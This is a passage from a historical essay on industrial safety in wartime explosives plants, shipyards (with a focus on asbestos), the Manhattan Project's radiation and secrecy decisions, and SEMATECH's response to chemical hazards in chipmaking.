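Kossoris cited the explosives industry as proof that "extremely hazardous industries can be properly safeguarded." Its workers had disabling injuries about a sixth as often as shipyard workers, and less than a third as often as workers making industrial chemicals. In 35 explosives plants that reported in both 1942 and 1943, injuries fell 28 percent while hours worked hardly changed.

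In 1943, explosives plants had fewer injuries per million hours worked than shipbuilding (5.3 compared with 31.5), but a larger share of them caused death or permanent total disability (4.6 percent compared with 0.4 percent). Multiplying each injury rate by this share gives about 0.24 such cases per million hours in explosives and 0.13 in shipbuilding, so an hour's work in an explosives plant was about twice as likely to cause death or permanent total disability. The explosives figure is based on only about 50 cases, so a single large explosion could change it substantially. In 1944 it fell to 0.14.

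Even that comparison may make the explosives plants look safer than they were. Temporary injuries there kept people off work for 26 days on average, against 14 in shipyards, which means few of the recorded injuries were minor. Good safety practice could explain this, but managers may also have moved slightly injured workers to easier jobs, which would have kept those injuries out of the count.

Some of the difference was surely real, though. The government owned most of the new explosives plants and hired experienced firms such as DuPont and Hercules to run them. Distance rules kept buildings far enough apart that an explosion in one would not set off the next, and managers limited how much explosive and how many people each building held. Distance limited deaths in an explosion but did little to prevent injuries such as crushed fingers, so the plants' low overall injury rate probably came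 more from the contractors' experience and discipline. In a shipyard, by contrast, many trades worked on the same hull at once, often above one another.

Managers of explosives plants also had a strong production motive for safety, because an explosion could destroy a building and stop its output immediately. A shipyard could keep working after someone fell from a scaffold. But handling explosives did not guarantee a low injury rate. Makers of heavy ammunition, many of whom also handled explosives, had an injury rate of 19.0 in 1943, close to the average for all manufacturing.

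### How shipyard workers died

*Fatal Work Injuries in Shipyards, 1943 and 1944* (McElroy and McCormack, 1945) reports that about 700 employees of private shipyards died from work injuries in those two years and another 173,000 had disabling injuries. Among the 655 deaths with detailed reports, falls from one level to another caused 39 percent, and moving objects, often crane loads, caused almost a quarter. Electric current killed 72 people, ten of whom had touched the filaments of broken light bulbs. Riggers, who attach loads to cranes, made up about 2 percent of the workforce and 15 percent of the dead.

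Many of these deaths had little to do with the speed of production. Scaffolds and catwalks without proper guards contributed to 48, and open manholes, hatchways and similar gaps to another 40. A railing or a hatch cover takes little time to install. McElroy and McCormack also found that workers had done something unsafe in 370 cases, most often by standing in a dangerous place. Some of these cases may have been partly a manager's mistake, since a worker in a crowded yard may have nowhere else to stand.

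In January and February 1943, the U.S. Navy and Maritime Commission approved common rules for private yards, *Minimum Requirements for Safety and Industrial Health in Contract Shipyards*. The rules listed the jobs that created health hazards and the ways to do them safely. Workers exposed to lead, for example, needed special ventilation or a respirator, along with periodic blood and urine tests. *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* (2011), a review article largely favorable to the Navy, reports that the asbestos rules called for yards to separate dusty work from other jobs and provide special ventilation or respirators, and recommended regular medical examinations.

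### Who could make a yard comply?

Congress and many states loosened limits on working hours for war production. In September 1940, for instance, a House committee held hearings on a bill to suspend the eight-hour daily limit on Maritime Commission contracts. The Walsh-Healey Act still prohibited hazardous conditions on government contracts, but no federal agency had general authority over workplace safety, and state labor departments did most of the inspecting. The Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* said the accident problem had proved largely solvable, and credited the technical knowledge of the department's Division of Labor Standards rather than enforcement. The Navy and the Maritime Commission had more influence over shipyards because they were the customers, but they also set the delivery dates.

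Union leaders pledged soon after Pearl Harbor not to strike during the war, and a federal board settled disputes instead. Union membership still grew, and the share of shipyard workers covered by union agreements rose from about 55 percent in 1940 to more than 92 percent by January 1944. Private shipyards still had 86 strikes and lockouts in 1943 and 63 in the first half of 1944, though these took up only about 0.06 percent of working time. The largest arose from firings and a racial dispute, which at least shows that workers would break the pledge over issues they cared about.

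Without striking, unions could still bargain, file grievances and complain to officials. In 1944 shipyard unions raised concerns about asbestos pipe insulation. Philip Drinker, a Harvard engineer and the Maritime Commission's chief health consultant, took their complaint to the Navy.

### What officials knew about asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat. Breathing its dust over a long period can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The Navy used large amounts of one variety, amosite, to insulate pipes and turbines because it was light, which let ships carry more guns, armor or ammunition.

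The danger of asbestos was known before the war. A British government study linked asbestos dust to lung scarring in 1930. In 1938 the U.S. Public Health Service studied 541 workers at asbestos textile factories and tentatively proposed a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air. Commander Charles Stephenson, the Navy's head of preventive medicine, wrote to its surgeon general in 1941: "I am certain that we are not protecting the men as we should." In 1942 Drinker inspected the Bath Iron Works in Maine and reported "a very real asbestos hazard" that required immediate action.

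When Drinker passed on the unions' complaint in 1944, he added that dust counts where the men worked were far higher than anyone would recommend. He asked for wetter material, better ventilation and more respirators. A Maritime Commission official replied that the water-repellent amosite in use had no satisfactory substitute and could not be applied properly when wet, and suggested respirators in confined spaces. The Navy approved a substitute for low-temperature pipes that year, but it did not stop work for which it had no substitute.

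### The reassuring survey of 1946

The most thorough wartime study was *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, published by Fleischer, Viles and colleagues in January 1946. Drinker was one of the four authors, and the other three were naval officers. The study began after an inspection at one private yard found heavy dust and a few workers who appeared to have asbestosis. The team then measured dust and examined chest X-rays of pipe coverers at two navy yards and two private ones.

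Only 3 of the 1,074 workers X-rayed had asbestosis, and all three had covered pipes for more than 20 years. The survey concluded that the work was "not a dangerous occupation," but its own exposure table undermines that conclusion. Only about 50 of the workers, or one in twenty, had more than ten years in the trade. In the two private yards, 26 workers had that much experience, and 3 of them had the disease. That rate, above one in ten, would have been alarming even from such a small group, but the overall rate was only 0.3 percent because the survey included hundreds of recent recruits who had not had time to fall ill.

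Another weakness of the sample was that the team X-rayed only 48 of 551 pipe coverers at one navy yard, all of them older men who worked in the shop. Air aboard ship at that yard held almost five times as much dust as air in the shop.

Fleischer and colleagues regarded counts below 5 million particles per cubic foot as a sign of good dust control. The averages they measured aboard ship ranged from 11 million to 142 million. They attributed the healthy X-rays to the fact that pipe coverers moved between dusty and cleaner jobs and did not always work with asbestos. This was reasonable, but the workers' short exposure explained the X-rays at least as well.

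The survey also shows that the 1943 rules had little effect on this hazard. The journal received the article in September 1945, more than two years after the rules took effect. It reported that yards seldom used temporary exhaust ventilation for pipe covering aboard ship and that very few workers wore respirators. Neither private yard had any exhaust ventilation for this work on its ships.

Early in 1945, Drinker described the dust risk at Bath as fairly serious. Later that year, sending the Navy the completed survey, he wrote that pipe covering was "most unlikely to cause ill health." He recommended sharing the conclusions with the insurance divisions of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the Maritime Commission, because both were worried about lawsuits from shipyard workers. The team's employers therefore had a financial interest in a reassuring result. But Drinker had criticized the yards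 before, and the team published the figures that reveal the error, so an honest mistake about a slow-developing disease is more likely than a cover-up.

### The disease that came later

Evidence against the survey's conclusion accumulated slowly. Marr's *Asbestos Exposure During Naval Vessel Overhaul* (1964) reported that one insulation worker at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard had died of asbestosis and that five others, with an average of 15 years' exposure, had retired on disability pay. The insulation shop had only 50 to 80 employees.

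In 1978 Selikoff and Hammond reported on 17,800 insulation workers in the United States and Canada whom they had followed for ten years. Less than 20 years after starting in the trade, 8 had died of asbestosis and 36 of lung cancer. After that point, 154 died of asbestosis and 449 of lung cancer, though the study covered a similar amount of observation time in both periods. Not all of these workers came from shipyards, but the delay would have been much the same for a pipe coverer hired in 1942, who could look healthy in 1946 and become seriously ill in the 1960s or 1970s.

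The survey had also examined only pipe coverers, who made up about one in 500 shipyard workers in 1943. Welders, electricians and others breathed the same air. At the British naval dockyard at Devonport, doctors had found 55 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos, by the end of 1973. Only two of the patients had worked directly with asbestos. Selikoff and Hammond estimated that about 4.5 million people worked in American shipyards during the war, many in conditions where they could have breathed asbestos, but nobody knows how many became ill as a result.

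Almost none of the harm from asbestos could appear in the wartime injury statistics. Of the 655 shipyard deaths that McElroy and McCormack examined, only 10 involved inhaling, absorbing or swallowing something, and the causes they listed were immediate ones such as welding fumes. A yard could therefore cut its injury rate by a quarter while its workers were still exposed to asbestos.

Accidents also deprived the yards of labor they needed. The Bureau calculated that work injuries in 1943 had already caused the loss of 56.8 million days of labor. Asbestosis caused almost no delay to wartime production, while ventilation and respirators took time and equipment. Pressure for production therefore gave managers a reason to prevent explosions and some reason to prevent falls, but discouraged them from controlling dust. Radiation at the atomic bomb plants posed a similar problem.

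Diseases that develop slowly are easier to prevent when doctors can detect exposure early. Blood and urine tests were meant to do this for lead. Chest X-rays could not detect asbestos exposure early, because they showed damage only years later. Dust counts could give a warning the same day, and the Navy already had high counts from its ships in 1944.

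## What did secrecy do to safety in the Manhattan Project?

Because the Manhattan Project was secret, people inside it set its radiation limits, decided when to exceed them and judged the results. Most of its workers did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb, and they could not see radiation as shipyard workers could see asbestos dust, so they were less able to complain about the danger. The War Department also kept out the Truman Committee, which had exposed the defective engines at Lockland. The main history of the project's radiation safety work is Hacker's *The dragon's tail* (1987).

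### Who looked after safety

The Manhattan Project's health and safety staffs all ultimately answered to General Groves, who was also responsible for the schedule. At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where physicists designed the first reactors, Robert Stone directed a Health Division that studied radiation injuries. Another section there built detectors to monitor workers, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*. Colonel Stafford Warren headed the Army's medical section, which covered the whole project, and Louis Hempelmann, a young doctor, ran health and safety at Los Alamos. Contractors such as DuPont had their own safety staffs. At Hanford, radiation protection specialists wrote work permits that workers had to review before starting a task, according to the National Park Service's *B Reactor Health Physics Exhibit*.

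The Manhattan Project relied on the tolerance dose, the exposure that specialists then thought a person could receive every day without harm. For X-rays and gamma rays, it was 0.1 roentgen (R) a day. Radioactive material inside the body had a separate limit, which specialists set at 0.1 microgram for radium after studying women who had licked their brushes while painting watch dials with it. Many of these women later developed diseased jaws or bone cancer.

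Plutonium was too new to have any known victims. The *ACHRE Report* (1995), from President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how the project's doctors first set a limit of 5 micrograms, based on a comparison with radium. They cut it to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal tests showed that plutonium settles in a different part of the bone than radium does. Wright Langham of Los Alamos wrote that the lower limit would take care of the "medico-legal aspect" and leave only a small chance of poisoning someone.

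In 1949 an international conference recommended limiting the plutonium in a worker's body to 0.1 microgram. Langham warned that this could have a "drastic effect on the efficiency and productivity" of Los Alamos. The following January, he and four other scientists met in Washington, and the official in charge settled on 0.5. The higher figure had scientific support, including new data on the dial painters. But Los Alamos, which stood to lose productivity under the lower limit, had a representative at the meeting, while the workers did not know about the debate.

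### Uranium on both sides of a wall

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in the bomb. If too much uranium-235 collects in one place, a chain reaction starts and can give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation. A bare ball of the metal needs about 50 kilograms to start one, but less than a kilogram can be enough in a water solution, because water slows neutrons down and makes them much more likely to split a nucleus. Someone who knew only how much uranium a bomb needed could have thought a tank of solution was safe.

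The plant's staff knew even less than that because of compartmentalization, the rule that people should learn only what their own jobs required. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and noticed a large number of boxes in one room. In 1944 Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Richard Feynman to deal with the problem, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*. Feynman found the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. In a passage quoted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, he recalled many more boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two rooms that are each safe alone may be dangerous together.

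Feynman had instructions not to tell the plant's employees about the danger. Oppenheimer had told him that if he met resistance, he should say that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility" for the plant's safety unless it gets what it asks for (Chemjobber, 2013, *Process Wednesday*). Feynman gave the warning, and the Army let him explain the danger. The warning worked because any officer who still insisted on secrecy would have been to blame for an accident.

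Feynman told this story decades later and enjoyed telling it, so some details may be exaggerated. Y-12 had no accidental chain reaction during the war, and it might have avoided one even without the visit. But secrecy rules kept the plant's own staff from understanding the danger, so the plant relied on visitors to notice it.

### DuPont's extra tubes

DuPont and the Army built Hanford's first large reactor in 11 months, finishing in September 1944, according to Gerber (1995). The physicist Eugene Wigner had designed it with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, because uranium was scarce in 1942 and the Chicago laboratory had told him to manage with 200 tons. DuPont built it with 2,004 tubes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that some scientists complained of the company's "excessive caution." The change came late, when the shield blocks that held the tubes were about to leave for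 Hanford, but a DuPont scientist interviewed by the Atomic Heritage Foundation recalled that the lost time was acceptable.

Soon after the reactor started, its power faded until the chain reaction stopped, and some hours later the reaction started again. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings, and the physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*. Fission produced radioactive iodine, which decayed into xenon-135, and the xenon absorbed the neutrons the chain reaction needed. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume. Enrico Fermi calculated that more fuel would overcome the effect, and the 504 extra tubes had room for it.

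DuPont's engineers had added the tubes as a margin for whatever might keep the reactor from reaching full power, without xenon in mind. A smaller reactor would not have hurt anyone, because xenon would have shut it down, so the margin protected the schedule more than the workers. But the engineers could argue for it only because the project had let them learn the physics, something it had not let the staff at Y-12 do.

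Participants disagree about who deserves the credit. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, one witness credited Fermi, while Wheeler credited George Graves, a DuPont engineer. Bankoff (2004), who worked on the project, complained that histories had neglected DuPont's engineers.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). That summer Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Nautilus'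 *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that they agreed the question needed more work but decided to keep building the bomb in the meantime, because they feared that Germany would get one first.

Emil Konopinski later checked the problem too, and in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, he set out the argument in a secret report with Teller and Cloyd Marvin. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it. The air would lose energy as its hot electrons gave off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a deliberately high estimate. The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter.

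The size of the bomb provided a much larger margin. To keep the reaction going, the hot air would have to fill a ball at least 57 meters in radius, which contains about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> nuclei. The margin was near its smallest at a temperature of 10 million electron volts (MeV), or about 100 billion degrees, when each nucleus has an average energy of about 15 MeV. Heating the nuclei alone to that temperature would take 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV, so the heating would require more than a million kilograms of plutonium. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms, of which little more than one kilogram split.

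The conclusion was sound, but everyone who checked it worked for the project, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, co-wrote the report. The report described its argument as complicated and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate and found it lower than the report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody had directly told them why the measurements mattered.

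A 1959 magazine article, as described by Nautilus, said Compton had decided that the project should continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated that figure, because the physicists' calculations compared energy gained with energy lost, which doesn't give a probability. The calculations also couldn't measure the remaining risk, which was that the physicists had overlooked something. Compton and Oppenheimer were taking this risk for everyone on Earth, and neither Congress nor the public knew that the question existed.

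### Fallout from the Trinity test

The project tested its first bomb, in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, describes the safety plan. The planners had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation, and pairs of monitors followed the fallout by road. Only Joseph Hoffman, a physicist, was authorized to order people out.

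The project's doctors advised participants to accept no more than 5 R at one time. They set an upper limit of 75 R over two weeks, more than 50 times what the tolerance dose would have allowed. They also raised the threshold for evacuation to a peak of 15 R an hour. They set these limits two days before the test, and no outsider reviewed them.

Groves had ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know the result when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Rain that night could have brought down dangerous amounts of fallout nearby. The leaders waited an hour and a half for the storm to pass, even though more people would then be awake to see the flash. The diplomatic timetable limited how long they could delay the test for safety.

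Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 R an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. Hoffman measured 15 R an hour east of the village of Bingham but did not order an evacuation, because the highest readings were in areas believed to be uninhabited. But the planners had missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson about a mile from the canyon. Project doctors found the family the next day and decided not to move them. Hempelmann later estimated that they received 49.4 R over six weeks, about 12 times the tolerance dose for that period. Rain had probably also washed fallout into their drinking water.

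After the Trinity test, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition dump had exploded. Secrecy would not have prevented an evacuation, which the Army would have blamed on gas shells, but it did prevent simpler precautions, such as advising families to stay indoors or use other water. It also failed to keep out a Soviet spy, Oscar Seborer, who was probably close enough to hear the countdown in the control bunker.

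The Ratliffs' dogs developed sores, and the government bought 75 injured cattle from local ranchers. Nobody reported obvious injuries to people. Decades later, Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." In 2020 the National Cancer Institute concluded that the doses were too uncertain for a firm estimate of how many cancers the fallout caused.

After the war the test crater became an attraction, and some scientists took their wives and children to see it. Hempelmann wrote that only people with scientific work to do there should enter, but the visits continued. The Health Group could give advice but could not close the site.

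### Iodine from Hanford

To extract plutonium, workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which sent radioactive iodine up the chimneys. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.

The simplest precaution was to store the fuel longer. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so another 30 days of storage would have reduced the release by about 93 percent (1 − 0.5<sup>30/8</sup>). The first plutonium would have arrived a month later, but with enough storage space, production would then have continued at the same rate. A month's delay mattered a great deal in early 1945, when Los Alamos was waiting for plutonium for the first bombs, but much less after Japan surrendered.

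Scientists did not know that people would take in most of the iodine through milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Even an open program would probably have missed this at first, but secrecy made the danger harder to discover or prepare for. When DuPont proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford, Groves refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project." In 1946 a biologist posing as a Department of Agriculture official visited farms and pretended to test the animals' general health. When the farmers weren't looking, he held a detector over the animals' thyroids, where iodine collects.

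Secrecy sometimes encouraged safer choices too. One speaker in an Atomic Heritage Foundation oral history recalled that Groves moved the reactors away from Tennessee partly because traces of radioactivity might reach Knoxville and reveal the project. The site in Washington State was about eight times as large and further from any big city, so it also put fewer people at risk.

### The plutonium injections

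In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a young chemist at Los Alamos, and some plutonium went into his mouth. Hempelmann pumped his stomach but could not tell how much plutonium remained in his body. The obvious method was to measure the plutonium in a worker's urine, but this required knowing what share of a dose the body excretes each day. Hempelmann asked for research on the problem, and Oppenheimer approved it, though he preferred that any biological studies be done elsewhere.

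Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, 11 of them at the University of Rochester. The researchers expected no immediate illness from such small doses. They knew cancer might appear 10 or 20 years later and thought they could avoid this risk by choosing patients who were likely to die sooner, but some patients lived for decades. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the results still help to protect plutonium workers. It found no evidence that the injections had injured anyone.

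It also found that no one had told patients at Rochester and California that they were in an experiment that could not benefit them. Only one of the 16 surviving charts recorded any consent, and that patient was injected after the government had begun to require consent. Secrecy was one reason, because doctors could not easily discuss a substance whose existence was classified, but doctors in the 1940s also often experimented on patients without asking. Yesley (1995), in *"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments*, thinks that most patients would have agreed if someone had explained that the research would protect war workers. Although Yesley was a lawyer at Los Alamos, this argument counts against the project, because it implies that the deception was unnecessary.

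In 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission considered releasing a report on two of the patients. An official objected that it could lead to "a devastating lawsuit." The commission kept the report secret because of publicity and legal liability rather than any risk of helping a foreign power, so a rule meant to protect the bomb now protected the people who had run the experiment.

### Was the record good for its time?

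Project officials claimed that injury rates at Oak Ridge and Hanford were 62 percent below those of private industry, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. This is plausible, because 62 percent below the 1943 factory average would be about 7.6 disabling injuries per million hours worked, and explosives plants had an even lower rate. But the officials were reporting on their own program, and injury rates would not have included cancers that appeared decades later.

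Los Alamos had 24 fatal accidents between 1943 and 1946, mostly in construction, and only four involved scientists. Two scientists died in experiments that physicists called "tickling the dragon's tail," in which they brought plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand. Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core in August 1945, a week after Japan's surrender was announced. In May 1946 Louis Slotin, who knew how Daghlian had died, was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell partly open above the same core when the screwdriver slipped. The war was no longer a reason to take such risks, but Los Alamos still had deadlines because it was preparing for more bomb tests that summer.

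The project's defenders can fairly say that it took radiation seriously. It hired specialists, built detectors and lowered its plutonium limit when new evidence arrived, while the shipyards were largely ignoring their own rules on asbestos. But the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that secrecy left the project with very little accountability. He is writing mainly about money and policy, but the argument also applies to safety. Both views can be right, because careful people can still set a limit too high when nobody is in a position to object.

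Some outside review was possible even without publicity. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." By 1949 daily iodine releases at Hanford had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, although the plant's work was still secret. The new managers were not fully independent, since they also wanted plutonium. In December 1949 they let Hanford release about 8,000 curies of iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plants.

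The public learned of that release only after February 1986, when the Department of Energy, responding to activists, published 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Many local people suspected that the government was still hiding data. A scientific committee's review in the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* found that the daily operating records were complete, so researchers could reconstruct the releases four decades later, though by then it was too late to warn anyone about the milk.

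## What did SEMATECH do about chemical hazards?

The chipmakers who founded SEMATECH in 1987 wanted to catch up with Japan, which had overtaken the United States in chip production in 1985. Chipmaking uses toxic gases, acids and solvents, but protecting workers from them was not among the consortium's official goals in its first five years.

### How the members ran the consortium

The fourteen founding companies, which included IBM, Intel, Motorola, AT&T and Digital Equipment, had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), members generally paid between $1 million and $15 million a year, depending on their chip sales and purchases, and each had one vote on the board. Equipment suppliers shared another vote. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended board meetings but could not vote.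 In its final report to the department, SEMATECH (1997) put the government's total contribution at $848 million and the members' at $863 million.

The consortium built a factory in Austin, Texas. Its task was to develop advanced manufacturing technology and pass it on to the members, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). In 1989 the members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the machines for their advanced plants from American suppliers, so they moved money toward improving those suppliers' equipment. That spending later gave SEMATECH a way to influence safety, because a machine's design largely determines what its operator breathes.

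In February 1990 SEMATECH's board adopted eight research objectives, none of which concerned workers' health or the environment. SEMATECH budgeted $12.8 million through 1992 for outside research on "contamination-free manufacturing," but the aim was to keep particles off wafers, the silicon disks on which companies make chips, rather than to protect workers or the environment.

### What the overseers examined

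Congress limited the public share of SEMATECH's research costs to half and required an annual operating plan and an independent financial audit, which GAO reviewed. GAO also reported on the consortium's work almost every year. *Federal Research* (1990) covered the decline of American equipment suppliers. In May 1991, GAO reported on technical progress and how well results were reaching members. In July 1992, it reported on technology and spending, and that September, *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) drew eight lessons for future consortia. Neither of the 1992 reports judged whether SEMATECH was protecting workers or the environment.

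GAO was answering congressional committees' questions, which were about money and competitiveness. The financial oversight worked well. GAO confirmed that the members had contributed more than the government in every year from 1988 to 1991.

Congress had also created an advisory council of business leaders and senior officials. Nearly two years later, the council still had too few members to conduct business, according to the GAO report *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities*.

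### Did glycol ethers cause miscarriages?

Chipmakers used solvents called glycol ethers in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that transfers a circuit pattern to a wafer. Workers could inhale the vapor or absorb the liquid through their skin. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommended treating two glycol ethers as potential reproductive hazards for men and women, according to NIOSH's publication list *Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

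Researchers then did three large American studies of miscarriage among chip workers. The table shows the relative risk, which is the miscarriage rate in the exposed group divided by the rate in the comparison group. Brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval. If it includes 1, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

| Study | Exposed group | Relative risk of miscarriage |
|---|---|---|
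| Digital Equipment | Women in the diffusion area | 2.2 (1.1–3.6) |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | All women in chip fabrication | 1.4 (0.95–2.1) |
| IBM | Women with high potential exposure to glycol ethers | 2.8 (1.4–5.6) |

The first study, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, covered a Digital plant in that state, and its results became known in 1986. About 18 percent of 398 pregnancies among unexposed women had ended in miscarriage, compared with 7 of 18 among women in the diffusion area, where furnaces alter the electrical properties of silicon, and 5 of 16 in photolithography, where workers used photoresist. The exposed groups were so small that two fewer miscarriages would have lowered the rate in diffusion from 39 to 28 percent. The researchers also relied on women's memories and could not link the miscarriages to a particular chemical.

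The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, commissioned a larger study from the University of California, Davis. *High-Risk High-Tech* (Paterson, 1993), an article critical of the industry, said the study covered 18,000 workers, but the main miscarriage analysis used about 900 pregnancies at 14 companies. About 15 percent of pregnancies among fabrication workers ended in miscarriage, compared with about 10 percent among other employees. Chance could explain this difference, but the risk also rose with exposure to glycol ethers, which is harder to attribute to chance. The team also gave about 400 women daily urine tests to detect early losses. Those results pointed in the same direction but came from only about 50 pregnancies.

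Johns Hopkins University researchers studied 1,150 pregnancies among female employees and the wives of male employees at IBM plants in New York and Vermont. Miscarriages were more common among women who worked with glycol ethers, but not clearly so among the wives of exposed men. The researchers estimated exposure from people's jobs rather than measuring it. The solvents also came in mixtures, so another ingredient could have contributed.

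Together these studies make a strong case, though none is conclusive alone. They covered different plants, and animal experiments had already shown that glycol ethers could harm embryos. The industry also paid for the research and had no reason to want this result.

A miscarriage can be as hard to trace to a workplace as the shipyard workers' asbestosis, even though it happens within months of exposure and asbestosis took decades to appear. If 50 fabrication workers at one plant became pregnant in a year, about five would miscarry at the lower rate in the Davis study, and seven or eight at the higher rate. No plant doctor could distinguish that difference from chance, so companies had to pool their records to detect it.

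By April 1996, 13 years after the NIOSH warning, most American chipmakers had voluntarily stopped using the ethylene-based glycol ethers, according to the NSF (1996), the federal science agency. The federal workplace regulator proposed stricter limits in 1993 but never adopted them. SEMATECH's final report does not list the change among the consortium's achievements, and the companies seem to have made the main decisions themselves.

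The founders could have known about the hazard when they set up SEMATECH in August 1987. NIOSH had issued its warning, and Digital, one of the founding members, had the results from its own plant.

### How outside groups put safety on the agenda

Chip companies had improved safety under outside pressure before. *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (Lécuyer, 2017) describes Silicon Valley plants in the 1970s where volunteers without safety training served on safety committees that the plant manager could overrule. Some cities required high walls around factory roofs to hide the smokestacks. The walls trapped fumes, which the ventilation system then drew back into the building. In 1980 a California study found that the illness rate in microelectronics was three times the state average for all industries.

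Labor activists publicized these dangers in the late 1970s, partly because they hoped to unionize the plants. They never succeeded, but the companies hired safety engineers and shared their best practices, and injuries and illnesses fell significantly in the early 1980s. This shows that competitors could cooperate on safety without a consortium if they had a strong enough reason.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* reports that the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor, community and environmental groups, asked SEMATECH after a meeting in August 1991 which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them. The campaign received no answer. In September, after a local organizer criticized SEMATECH in the press, the consortium wrote that it would end the discussions. In November the campaign published its letters to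 two congressmen, and on the same day SEMATECH wrote that it was still "open to constructive dialogue." By late January 1992 SEMATECH had not supplied a list of the substances.

The campaign was well timed. SEMATECH's original five-year charter was due to expire in 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1991), and the consortium wanted Congress to keep funding it. Two of its members, LSI Logic and Micron, were leaving. Campaigners asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal with its own budget, and they lobbied Ron Dellums, a California congressman.

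They largely succeeded. Paterson reports that in the 1993 defense authorization, Congress set aside $10 million, about 5 percent of SEMATECH's annual budget, for research on cleaner chipmaking and required SEMATECH to consult environmental and labor groups about how to spend it. According to SEMATECH, however, the spending levels for 1993 to 1995 were recommendations in committee reports and did not have the force of law. The table of contents of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) lists no section on SEMATECH under the research title, which fits SEMATECH's account. The distinction probably made little practical difference, because SEMATECH needed a new grant every year and so had good reason to follow the committees' recommendations.

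SEMATECH had done some work on chemical hazards before Congress stepped in. By January 1992 it had demonstrated a way to purify and reuse acid, and had replaced some arsine, a poisonous gas, with solid arsenic, which cannot spread through a room like a leaking gas. A year later, a spokesman told Paterson that SEMATECH had also backed research on safety guidelines for equipment. The campaign therefore did not start all of this work. But afterwards SEMATECH reported its spending on environment, safety and health to DARPA every year, and made solutions in this area one of its strategic objectives.

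SEMATECH led development of a 15-year industry plan that covered worker protection, safer machines, and the use of chemicals, energy and water. Labor and environmental organizations reviewed drafts. SEMATECH also co-hosted international symposia on water conservation, global warming and ergonomics.

The consortium reported that it spent more than recommended in all three years, sometimes more than double. This shows that it took the program seriously, but not how much of the money protected workers. Recycling acid, for example, counts as environmental work and also reduces a company's chemical bill.

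### One set of demands for every supplier

SEMATECH's main advantage over a single company was its influence over suppliers. Suppose a better enclosure for a machine that uses toxic gas costs $700,000 to design. A chipmaker that orders ten of these machines and is the only customer to ask for the enclosure pays $70,000 per machine for the design. If fourteen companies each order ten machines with the same enclosure, the design cost drops to $5,000 per machine. No company loses ground to its rivals by asking for it, and the supplier doesn't have to design fourteen versions.

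SEMATECH had already shown that it could set common standards for suppliers on ordinary specifications. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy different customers. A SEMATECH team ranked them, the top ten became the standard version, and development took nine months less. One member told GAO that SEMATECH could impose standards on suppliers that no chipmaker could have imposed alone.

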